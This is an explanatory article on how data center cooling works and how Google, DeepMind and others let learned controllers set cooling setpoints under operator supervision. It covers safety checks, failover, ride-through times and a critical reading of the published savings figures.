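# Autonomous AI control of data center cooling and facility operations

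## How is a data center cooled, and what do its operators do?

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling plant must continuously move outdoors. For decades, on-site control systems have run the plant by fixed rules, supervised by facility operators, the staff who run and maintain the power and cooling equipment but not the servers or their software. Since 2018, when Google gave AI software direct control of cooling in some of its data centers, other companies have also let software choose temperatures, flow rates and which equipment to run. Operators supervise the software and can override it. Whether they could run the plant themselves at short notice depends first on how the plant removes heat and how long the servers can keep running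 if cooling stops.

### From the server to the outdoors

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside each server draw cool air over the chips and blow it out warm at the back. The racks (cabinets that hold the servers) stand in rows so that cold air fills one aisle and hot air fills the next. An air handler, a large cabinet with fans and a coil of water-filled tubes, pulls the hot air across its coil. The water absorbs the heat, and the cooled air goes back to the servers.

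The warmed water then flows to the chiller plant, which consists of the chillers, cooling towers, pumps and pipes that make cold water and reject heat outdoors. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from this chilled-water loop to a hotter loop of condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to a cooling tower outside, where part of it evaporates and the rest comes back cooler. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the same process in two commercial buildings where DeepMind and Google tested AI control. They add that the plant needs its chillers only when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach, is not well below the temperature of the warm water. On colder or drier days, the tower can cool the water without the chillers. Engineers call this free cooling, although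 the pumps and fans still use power.

Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water. Based on their heat capacities, removing 100 kW from one rack takes about 8 cubic meters of air per second or about 2.4 liters of water per second, if the fluid warms by 10 °C. This hardly mattered when racks drew 10 to 20 kW, which Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads* gives as the comfortable range for air cooling, but AI racks now exceed 100 kW. In *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 3*, a February 2026 podcast from the ASHRAE Journal, published by the American society of heating and cooling engineers, an engineer spoke of racks at 400 to 500 kW and said that 1 MW racks already existed.

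Liquid cooling brings the coolant closer to the chip, and designs differ in how close. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) lists heat exchangers in the rear door of the rack, metal cold plates bonded to the processors ("direct-to-chip"), and immersion of whole servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Direct-to-chip has become the standard for AI, according to ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*. It adds a stage to the heat path, because coolant heated at the cold plates returns to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a set of pumps and a heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids. The CDU also regulates the flow, temperature and pressure of the coolant it sends back to the racks. In most such servers, fans still cool the lower-power parts, so the hall needs an air system too.

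NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's newest machines, the Rubin generation, as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans. Coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, warm enough to be cooled for nearly the whole year by a dry cooler, which is essentially a large outdoor radiator. An NVIDIA director says some climates might still require chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. This fits an independent estimate in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), which puts the threshold for year-round free cooling anywhere in the world at 49 °C with dry coolers and 33 °C with evaporative ones. But in June 2025, a specialist suggested on ASHRAE Journal's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 2* that the days of 40 to 45 °C coolant might be over for the densest chips, so it is not very clear which way coolant temperatures will go. Most data centers are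 still air-cooled.

### Who or what sets the temperatures

Local feedback controllers make the fastest adjustments. Each is designed to keep a value, such as a water temperature, close to a target called a setpoint. For example, a chiller might have a setpoint of 7 °C for the water leaving it. Its controller repeatedly measures the water's temperature, compares it with the setpoint and adjusts the compressor. Valves, pumps and fans have similar control loops.

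Above them, the on-site building management system (BMS) reads sensors and commands cooling and other building equipment. It follows a sequence of operations, a set of fixed rules that determine which equipment runs and at what setpoints. For example, a rule might start a third chiller once two have been near full load for ten minutes. Luo and colleagues explain that such rules waste energy because the number of possible setpoint combinations is enormous, the best combination shifts with weather and load, and the equipment changes with age.

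Supervisory control is the top layer. It chooses setpoints for the controllers below, which make the fast adjustments. An engineer, an optimization program, or a trained neural network can do this job. In trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI took in about 50 measurements every five minutes and sent back 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. The BMS ran safety checks on each instruction and could change it before it reached a machine. The BMS could also go back to its own rules.

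"Manual takeover" can be easy or hard, depending on what has failed. If only the AI layer fails, the building management system (BMS) can keep controlling the cooling by its rules, and an operator may only need to check a few setpoints. If the BMS has failed too, someone has to walk to the pumps and chillers and run each one from its own panel, with no screen showing the whole plant.

### How engineers measure efficiency and spare capacity

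Companies usually justify AI control by the energy it saves, and the usual yardstick is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total facility power ÷ power used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no power. ASHRAE gives about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs and close to 1.10 for well-integrated liquid-cooled ones. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports a PUE of around 1.05 for the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which is cooled by warm-water loops. Its computing load averages about 12 MW, and everything else uses roughly 0.6 MW. The paper also found that PUE rises when the computing load is low, because some pump and fan power stays fixed. A site's PUE can therefore change with its computing load even if the operators don't adjust the cooling.

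For the chiller plant alone, engineers use kW per ton: the electrical power the plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers, so that lower is better. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW. Suppose a plant removes 1 MW of heat, or about 285 tons, at 0.6 kW per ton. It draws about 170 kW, which adds 0.17 to the PUE if all the heat comes from computing equipment. (The 0.6 is a round number for illustration.)

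Redundancy is described relative to N, the number of units that the full load requires. A hall that needs three chillers and has four is N+1. With five it is N+2, and can lose one chiller while another is under maintenance. Sty gives N+1 as typical for CDUs. The notation doesn't account for what the units share, so four chillers can all stop together if their common power supply fails or the same faulty control rule governs them. Spares designed for air-cooled halls may also not protect liquid-cooled ones, because of the time they take to start. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals with a December 2025 deadline, warns that the industry's existing backup infrastructure will likely fail to prevent failures of liquid-cooled systems.

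### A facility operator's shift

Practice differs from site to site, but a shift usually starts with a handover. The outgoing operator tells the incoming one which chiller is down for repair, which alarm keeps coming back, and which contractors are due. The incoming operator then walks the plant rooms, looking for leaks, listening for grinding bearings, and checking gauge readings against the BMS screen. This comparison can reveal a sensor that has drifted, even when its readings look normal on the screen.

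Much of the rest is maintenance, such as changing filters, clearing strainers, treating cooling-tower water and test-running generators. Liquid cooling adds a good deal more. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) calls for a proper flush and fill before service, a fluid maintenance plan afterwards and round-the-clock monitoring. The server loop has to be very clean. "You got to be able to drink milk out of that pipe," one of the ASHRAE engineers said on ASHRAE Journal's podcast. He added that getting the air out of a new system takes days, if not weeks. Any air left inside can overheat servers. Nobody on the panel could say whether two brands of glycol coolant are safe to mix, which matters when an operator needs to top up a system and has only a different brand.

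Operators also interrupt this work to respond to alarms. They have to judge whether a high-temperature alarm comes from a hot room or a faulty sensor, and when one electrical fault sets off dozens of alarms, they have to work out which one points to the fault. They also switch equipment, which can mean bringing a standby pump up to speed before stopping the one on duty, opening and closing valves in the right order, or moving a load from one power feed to another. Specialist contractors do much of the heavy repair, but the operator isolates the machine, locks off its power, briefs the crew, and returns the machine to service when they finish.

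Operators follow written procedures for most of these tasks. A standard operating procedure gives the steps of a routine task, such as switching from one chiller to another. A maintenance procedure, which many sites call a method of procedure, describes a particular job, its risks, and the point at which the crew should stop and back out. An emergency operating procedure (EOP) gives the steps for making the plant safe and restoring it after a given failure.

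AI supervisory control takes over a fairly small part of this list. It picks setpoints and decides which machines run, while people still handle the strainers, leaks and contractors. But operators also learn how the plant behaves by choosing setpoints and watching the response, and that knowledge matters if the cooling fails.

### How long the servers last without cooling

Ride-through time is how long equipment stays within safe temperatures after cooling stops. A first estimate takes one formula:

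time = mass × specific heat × permitted temperature rise ÷ heat output

Without cooling, the air in a hypothetical hall with 1 MW of servers and 2,000 cubic meters of air would warm by 10 °C in about 24 seconds if nothing else absorbed heat. The air weighs about 2,400 kg, and each kilogram absorbs about 1 kilojoule per degree, so a 10 °C rise takes about 24 megajoules, which the servers give off in that time. A real hall warms more slowly because its racks and walls also absorb heat.

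A 50 cubic meter tank of chilled water with 6 °C of usable range can absorb roughly 1,260 megajoules, since water holds about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. That adds about 21 minutes of cooling if the pumps and fans keep power. If they lose it, the first estimate still applies.

Warm-water designs save energy but shrink the tank's usable temperature range. *Rethinking thermal storage as a capacity tool*, an Uptime Institute analysis (Talib, 2026), puts the difference between supply and return water in conventional systems at up to 10 °C. At 10 °C, the same tank would last 35 minutes. With facility water at 17 °C or above, the difference is often smaller, so the tank has to be larger. Ice takes less space, but Talib rules it out as the only backup because it takes 12 to 15 minutes to deliver water at the design temperature.

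Pumps and fans also stop easily. Servers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep them running until generators start, but ASHRAE notes that chillers and pumps typically have no UPS. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling equipment, warns that a voltage dip of 10 to 15% can trip the equipment's drives and that temperatures can then climb 10 °C in under 30 seconds. Vertiv has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but its figure for the temperature rise is close to the air-only estimate above.

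According to the better evidence, air-cooled halls typically had at least one minute after a cooling failure, and often several, before servers had to slow down to protect themselves. ASHRAE puts the time constant of air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes. This is the time a temperature takes to cover about 63% of the way to its new level, so it measures how slowly the servers heat up, not how long they can safely run without cooling. Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) still said that cooling failures "can be tolerated for minutes rather than seconds".

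That no longer holds with direct-to-chip cooling. ASHRAE reports that a fully loaded processor begins to throttle, or cut its own speed to limit heat, about 30 seconds after coolant stops flowing past it. The measurement comes from Binghamton University research published in 2018, on hardware rated at no more than 160 watts. Processors had reached 750 watts by mid-2025, so the time for a current AI rack is probably shorter, but nobody has published how much shorter. In Vertiv's *DCD AI Week*, a Vertiv executive says that the fluid cannot stop "for more than a second", which is a vendor's design rule and not a measurement. ASHRAE had only just awarded a new research project, to cover chips of up to 1,000 watts, when ASHRAE Journal recorded its February 2026 episode, and designers then had no guidance on how fast coolant may safely warm. It is also not known how much less time there is when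 the coolant starts at 45 °C instead of 30 °C.

How quickly a data center overheats depends on which part of the cooling system fails. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes keeps absorbing heat, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (Seymour, 2024) says an air-cooled hall on a chilled-water loop may not overheat for many minutes or even hours. A fault confined to one row also gives staff more time to respond. Graham's *Data Center Cooling* describes a German developer's simulation in which a row's rear-door cooler lost its water and staff had 16 minutes before the air entering nearby racks grew too hot.

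*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports simulations by the engineering firm Cundall of a whole chilled-water network during a complete loss of mains power. In one scenario, with no backup power for pumps and fans and no storage tanks, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. UPS power for the pumps and fans delayed the rise. Thermal storage helped most. With it, the water reaching every CDU in the liquid-cooled design stayed within acceptable limits throughout the failure. Cundall checked the model against a live test from October 2025, and the modelled temperatures of water entering and leaving the storage tanks were within 0.2 °C of those measured. The test therefore supports the claims about the plant better than any claim about the chips.

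When a liquid-cooled rack loses flow, its servers depend on automatic changeover and backed-up pumps, because nobody can walk to a pump room and restart a pump in 30 seconds. If those protections fail, the servers throttle before an operator has read the alarm. Operators can still help when a tank or a large water loop provides minutes or hours of cooling, mostly by restarting the chillers. Restarting them can be difficult. Wild points to Sydney, where the returning water had grown so warm that it could overpressure the chillers' evaporators, and restarted chillers shut down again within minutes.

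## How did Google hand its cooling to AI?

Google automated the choice of cooling settings in stages. In 2014, one of its engineers built a neural network that predicted how efficiently a data center would run. By 2016, a larger system, developed with the company's AI lab DeepMind, was recommending settings for staff to apply. In August 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that the software controlled the cooling directly in "multiple" data centers, with operators supervising. Almost all the public evidence comes from the people who built the system.

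### A model that predicted PUE

Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data center team, began the work as a "20 percent project", the company's term for work outside an employee's official job. Google's vice president for data centers described the project in *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014). Google had plenty of sensor data and had cut its average PUE from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013. But with fewer easy savings left, its gains were shrinking.

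In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao trained a neural network, a program that learns a relationship from examples by adjusting its internal weights. The network predicted PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, weather, pump speeds, and how many chillers and cooling towers were running. The examples were 184,435 readings taken five minutes apart over about two years. Gao trained the network on 70% of them and kept the rest for checking and testing. On the test data, its PUE predictions were off by an average of 0.004.

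Google described an error of 0.004 in predicted PUE as 99.6% accuracy, which is correct for a PUE near 1.1. But only the part above 1.0 is overhead, and 0.004 is 4% of an overhead of 0.10. Gao also shuffled the readings before dividing them, so for most test readings, the training data included a reading taken five minutes earlier or later. This made the test easier than predicting next summer's PUE. The errors also grew when PUE rose above 1.14, where the network had few examples to learn from.

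Changes to working plants are better evidence. Gao's model predicted that supplying water 3 °F (1.7 °C) warmer to the server floor would lower PUE by about 0.005. Staff tried it for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of data from similar weather and server loads. PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the cooling towers worked alone, but didn't change when the chillers were also running. Another time, electrical work forced Google to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. The team used simulations and local expertise to find settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02.

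The model also showed why running more cooling towers can save energy. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so two towers at half speed need a quarter of the fan power of one at full speed (2 × ½³ = ¼).

At this stage people still made every change. The conference report *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE* (2014) describes the system as advising facility engineers, with no control over the machinery. The report puts the savings at 8 to 25% of cooling energy, 15% on average, and says Google chose the first site because it had the cleanest data. Gao warned that the model could be less accurate in conditions with little data, and left analysts and operators to judge its predictions. The Register (2014) pointed out that Google wasn't the first to use neural networks for data center monitoring.

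### Recommendations for staff to carry out

DeepMind's researchers extended the model to make forecasts. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes an ensemble, or group, of neural networks trained to predict future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could avoid settings likely to take the plant outside its limits.

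A single recommendation covered several parts of the plant. An example in the patent *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020) combines a cooling tower setpoint of 68 degrees with a valve position, a pump speed of 500 rpm and ten running cooling units.

Evans and Gao tested the system at one live data center and reported 40% less energy for cooling. Their chart of a "typical day" shows PUE dropping when staff turned the recommendations on and rising again when they turned them off. Switching the system on and off in the same building removes many differences that would distort a comparison between sites. However, the post includes only one chart and doesn't give the number of test days or the season. It also describes the saving as both "up to 40 percent" and a consistent 40%.

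The 40% cut in cooling energy had a much smaller effect on the whole site's power use. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which means that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. If the site started near Google's average PUE of 1.12, its PUE fell by 0.018. That saved about 1.6% of the site's total power, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. They had tested a different controller at Google that used model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes a short plan and carries out only its first step. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), this controller set fan speeds and water flow in the air handlers on the server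 floor. Its 17.9% cost saving is much better documented, but it covers a different part of the cooling system, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 40% claim.

### Why staff stopped entering the settings

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned some new practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without entering the settings themselves.

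The post doesn't give the frequency of the recommendations, but if they arrived every five minutes, as in the later system, an operator would have had to read, check and enter 288 sets of changes a day. Acting on only a few would have taken less work but given up some of the savings.

The operators' complaint may not have been the only reason. In January 2017, Evans and colleagues filed their patent, which already allowed the software to send settings straight to the control system. Google first filed a patent application on direct control that April. Gamble and Gao don't date the operators' feedback, so it may have come before both filings.

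When staff entered the settings, they looked at each change before it reached the plant and learned a little about how the plant responded. Direct control took away this useful review and learning along with the work.

### The five-minute loop

Under direct control, the software repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors and sends it to Google's cloud.
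2. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety limits.
4. It sends the settings back to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

This is supervisory control, so the local controllers keep adjusting valves, pumps and fans between cycles. They have to because a liquid-cooled processor that loses coolant can start to throttle long before the next instructions are due.

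### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most in a single phrase each. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022) explains how several could work. Because it is a patent application, the design it describes may differ from what Google installed.

Uncertainty estimation guards against acting on poor predictions, which are most likely in conditions that were rare in the model's training data, such as freak weather. The software calculates its confidence that each possible action is a good one and drops those with low confidence. Evans and colleagues' patent describes one way to do this, in which several networks score the same settings and the settings with conflicting scores move down the ranking. However, networks trained on one plant's history can also all produce the same wrong answer.

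Two-layer verification is meant to stop unsafe instructions from reaching the machines. The cloud software checks its choice against limits set by operators, and the local control system then runs its own check. In Gao and colleagues' example, a site is already running its maximum of ten cooling towers, so the local controller rejects the AI's instruction to start an eleventh. It can also reject a setting that changes too fast, or treat wild swings in recent settings as a sign that the model has become unstable.

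These checks depend on accurate measurements. Gao and colleagues' controller checks for sensor readings outside an acceptable range, but a sensor that has drifted by two degrees would probably go undetected until an operator compared it with the gauge.

After the settings take effect, the system continuously monitors whether AI control breaks a safety limit. Settings that pass every check can still let the water get too warm, perhaps because the prediction was inaccurate or a pump is weaker than modeled.

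If it does, automatic failover puts the plant into a "neutral state". Gamble and Gao don't define the term. In the patent application, the local controller may hold the last known good settings and then start taking new ones from a default control system.

Smooth transfer prevents the changeover itself from causing a disturbance. If the AI has been running five towers slowly and the site's ordinary rules require three at higher speed, an abrupt switch could disrupt the water temperature just when the plant needs to be steady.

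If the link between the cloud and the plant failed unnoticed, the plant could stay on old settings while the weather or the server load changed. Constant communication between the two guards against this. Gao and colleagues describe an optional "heartbeat", a regular signal that confirms the connection. If the local controller receives nothing from the AI for longer than a set time, it returns to the default rules.

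Those backup rules are a safety mechanism too. Without them, operators would have to choose every setting themselves whenever the AI stopped.

Human override is for problems that the automatic checks miss, such as a grinding bearing that an operator hears or a cooling tower that a contractor is about to isolate. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the software's, but this safeguard depends on someone noticing the problem.

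Under the design in the patent application, the controller also returns to the default rules when equipment in the facility fails, leaving the operators with conventional automation. If those rules can't handle the failure, the operators have to take over manually and run a damaged plant that the AI was managing a few minutes earlier.

### What operators decide and what the software decides

Operators decide whether the AI runs and set the boundaries within which it chooses the settings. The patents' examples of these settings include cooling tower temperatures, valve positions, pump speeds and the number of cooling units running.

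Gamble and Gao say there are billions of possible actions. Just seven settings with 21 possible values each give about 1.8 billion combinations. An operator can check that a choice is within limits but can't compare it with all the alternatives, so they mostly have to judge it by its results.

The AI sometimes made choices that operators did not expect. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch, the AI at a Midwestern site changed the plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the new settings were right for saving energy, though an operator expecting a tornado may care more about spare capacity than efficiency. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao says the AI also suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat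 away, when conventional logic called for increasing it.

Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator who had worked closely with the system, was impressed that it learned to "take advantage of winter conditions and produce colder than normal water". Chilling water takes less energy in cold weather, and colder water reduces the energy needed for cooling inside the building. Gao's 2014 experiment, however, had saved energy by making the water warmer. Both approaches can save energy because the best temperature depends on the weather and on which machines are running, which a fixed rule can easily miss. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," Fuenffinger said. He is the only operator Gamble and Gao quote, and he wasn't a detached observer, since the patent application names him as an inventor.

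### What the savings figures measure

Google's figures for the three systems have different baselines:

| System | Who carried out the settings | Reported improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model, 2014 | Staff | 8–25% less cooling energy, 15% on average | Earlier performance |
| Recommendations, 2016 | Staff | Up to 40% less cooling energy | The same site with recommendations off |
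| Direct control, at launch | Software | 12% less power per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Direct control, nine months later | Software | About 30% less power per ton of cooling | Performance before AI control |

The 30% and 40% figures should not be compounded into a 58% cut, which Google has not claimed. The 2018 baseline is performance "before AI control", and Gamble and Gao don't say whether staff were already following the recommendations then.

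In the plant from the previous section, which removes 1 MW of heat at 0.6 kW per ton, a 30% improvement would cut the power draw from about 170 kW to 120 kW. Google limited its system to a narrow operating range, putting safety ahead of further savings, and said it would widen the range as the technology matured. The narrow range may be one reason the 2018 figure is lower than the 2016 figure, though it is hard to tell because the two use different measures.

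Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to more training data. Their chart covers September 2017 to July 2018, when the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. This fits their explanation, but the seasons also changed, and Google may have added sites or adjusted the limits. The chart also shows a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had been in place for only "a matter of months", with no explanation of how the earlier months count. The improvement is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it came from learning.

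Google's company-wide average power usage effectiveness (PUE) doesn't show whether AI control saved energy. In August 2018, the trade publication Electronics Cooling noted that the average was still around 1.12, the same as in 2013. Even if every site had cut its cooling energy by 30%, and cooling was the same share of overhead as at the 2016 test site, the average would have fallen only to about 1.11.

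### What Google has said since 2018

The 2018 announcement omits most of the information needed to judge how well people and software worked together, including the number of sites, how often operators left AI control, how often the local checks rejected an instruction, and whether any failover went badly. Google called the system safe and dependable, and it may well have been, but outsiders have no failure record to check. It is also unknown whether operators practiced running the plant without the AI.

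There is little public record of the system after that. Gao told Trellis in 2018 that Google planned to extend it to more sites. In 2019, he and another DeepMind engineer, Vedavyas Panneershelvam, founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to industry, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls*. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao* shows that Google received a patent on direct control in November 2023, but the patent is little evidence of where the company uses it.

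According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), DeepMind's neural networks spread across Google's global fleet, beginning in 2016, but Google's 2018 announcement mentions only "multiple" data centers. The magazine is not very reliable, since it reports the 15% cut in PUE overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to below 1.0, which is impossible.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators can save. Google's latest disclosure about data center automation, described in Clark's *Import AI 483* (2026), concerns HardwareDx, which helps Google diagnose and fix failures in its computers, not in its cooling equipment.

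## How does a learned controller choose actions and stay within limits?

Google has published little about how its controller predicts the results of possible settings and chooses among them. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, described in detail a controller they tested at two commercial sites. They called its core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centers. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it is harder to teach software what each setting does without risky experiments on a working plant, and to write down every limit that experienced staff know.

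### Predict, discard, choose

Every five minutes, the controller takes in 50 measurements, selected from 176, and has about a minute to choose 12 values. These include the temperature setpoint of each chiller, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and towers to run. Even four options for each adjustable setting would give about 10 million combinations. The software removes those that break fixed limits on the settings themselves and keeps up to about 100,000 candidates. Most are close to the current settings, but a few differ more.

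For every candidate, each of ten neural networks then predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and 24 measurements that have limits, such as the highest temperature the chilled water will reach in that time. The networks have the same design, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order, so their predictions tend to differ most where data is scarce. The controller uses the average of the ten networks' predictions as its own prediction and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they differ, as its uncertainty. It retrains the networks daily on all the data collected so far.

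Two rules turn these predictions into a choice. The controller first discards any action for which:

predicted value + α × uncertainty > limit

From the remaining actions, it normally picks the one with the lowest:

predicted energy use + α × uncertainty

The number α (alpha) sets how cautious the controller is, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1. Here is an invented example with three actions and a chilled-water limit of 7.0 °C:

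| Action | Predicted power | Highest predicted water temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 kW | 6.9 ± 0.3 °C | 7.2 °C | Discarded |
| B | 310 ± 25 kW | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 6.7 °C | 335 kW |
| C | 320 ± 5 kW | 6.4 ± 0.1 °C | 6.5 °C | 325 kW |

Action A has the lowest predicted energy use, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but adding the uncertainty to that prediction puts it above the limit. Action B is predicted to use less energy than C, but the networks' predictions vary much more for B, so the controller picks C.

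The temperature rule makes a violation less likely but can't rule it out. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve, an action exactly on the boundary would still have about a one in six chance of breaking the limit. The software can guarantee only the limits on the settings themselves, because it can check those values before sending them.

In about one of every 20 decisions, the controller explores. It treats uncertainty as a bonus instead of a penalty and picks an action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be picked. In the example, B would become more likely than C, while A would stay excluded. At 288 decisions a day, the controller runs about 14 of these small experiments, which an operator watching the screen may struggle to tell from ordinary choices.

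Luo and colleagues used fixed rules written by people to decide how many chillers to run, and the networks chose the other settings. They did this because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, while the sites let each chiller start or stop no more than once every two hours to protect the equipment.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to choose actions by their measured or predicted long-run results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning, but excludes Google's data centers unless a public primary source confirms that Google used reinforcement learning there rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues come close to confirming it by describing Google's method as similar to their "core RL algorithm". The label matters little to an operator, especially when the controller considers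 results over only 15 minutes.

Google's controller probably had an easier task than the one Luo and colleagues describe. They say theirs had to manage more equipment and stay within many more limits, and that cooling demand varies more in a commercial building than in a Google data center.

### Teaching the networks what a setting does

Both sites had historical records, but the fixed rules had often used the same settings throughout. The networks could therefore predict energy use fairly well from the weather and the load alone, and they learned to ignore the settings. This hardly reduced their accuracy on the old data, but a controller needs to predict how different settings affect energy use in order to choose between them.

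Luo and colleagues caught the problem by testing the networks against facts cooling engineers already knew. For example, records from one plant showed that two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predictions moved in the right direction. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships, and the combined test score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

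The team also gave each part of the network only the inputs that mattered to its predictions, but the network still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. One remedy was to train only on data from periods when the AI was in control. The team had about ten times as much data from periods under the fixed rules, but the AI's data covered a wider range of settings, partly because of its experiments.

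### Trials at two sites

Luo and colleagues ran the trials with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both trials controlled live plants, but neither site was a data center.

The AI and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's actions wouldn't affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This is a much better test than Google's comparison with performance "before AI control".

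Under AI control, the chiller plant used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use building than it did under the rules. The AI kept temperatures and other measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned those rules before the trials, so the savings over an average, untuned plant might be larger. Luo and colleagues charted the savings during one trial and found that they grew, but could not tell whether the cause was more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

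Savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the software has fewer options when equipment is running close to full capacity. The trials took place as the seasons changed, so they provide less evidence about the hottest months. A full data center may resemble the high-load case, although its spare machines give the software some choice. Operators also have less time to respond if cooling fails on a hot day at high load, so AI control may save the least energy when it would be hardest for them to take over.

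### Writing down what facility managers know

Facility managers can usually tell when something is wrong, but listing every such situation in advance, in mathematical form, is much harder. The managers at the two sites had never had to do it. After long discussions, the team arrived at 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. One temperature limit was a nested formula involving six other values, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

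At some steps, the limits conflicted and the controller discarded every candidate action, so control went back to the fixed rules. The team then had to work out with Trane which limits were in conflict and which were necessary. In other cases, the team noticed that the fixed rules produced actions that the AI's limits did not allow, and relaxed those limits.

These mistakes were fairly easy to find because the AI stopped or seemed too restricted. A missing limit would be harder to notice, since the controller would keep running and might look efficient. Someone would have to recognize that the plant was in a bad state, which takes the same experience the managers had struggled to put into formulas.

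The trials made it easier to leave AI control than to return to it. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the AI's instructions. The plant went back to its rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce an action. Either DeepMind's team or the provider of the management system could also end AI control at any time, but only Trane could turn it back on.

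### When the sensors drift

A learned controller also depends on sensors whose readings change with age. At one site, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, although the two should have roughly matched. The limit for the main pipe was 45 °F (7.2 °C). Setting the chiller to 45 °F would have produced water that measured 43 °F in the main pipe, colder than necessary. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, and the sensor on the main pipe then read 45 °F.

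This saved energy but made the setpoint misleading. An operator who took over and saw 47 °F might reasonably think it was a mistake. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the AI would have held the wrong temperature while appearing to stay within its limit.

Repairs can also cause problems. When a technician recalibrates a sensor, its readings jump, and the networks may keep using the old relationship until they have enough new data. Similarly, cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger suddenly improves the chiller's efficiency after months or years of slow decline. Daily retraining helps, but each day adds only about 300 readings.

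Luo and colleagues also found sensors that were stuck, gave physically impossible readings, or used units that didn't match those in the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during live control. The team discovered others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had returned to its fixed rules.

### Three hours of random exploration

A few years earlier, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial of a simpler method on many dozens of air handlers at a live Google data center. The system started with a model that predicted no change and learned by making random adjustments for three hours.

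During the experiments, each fan and valve setting stayed within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and could change only by a limited amount at each step. Within those bounds, each setting moved up and down at random while the software recorded how temperatures and air pressures responded.

From this data, the software fitted a linear model, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of recent readings, recent settings, server load and incoming water temperature. This approximation was good enough within the plant's normal range, although the true behavior isn't linear. The regular layout of the floor also helped, because air handlers in similar positions could share weights.

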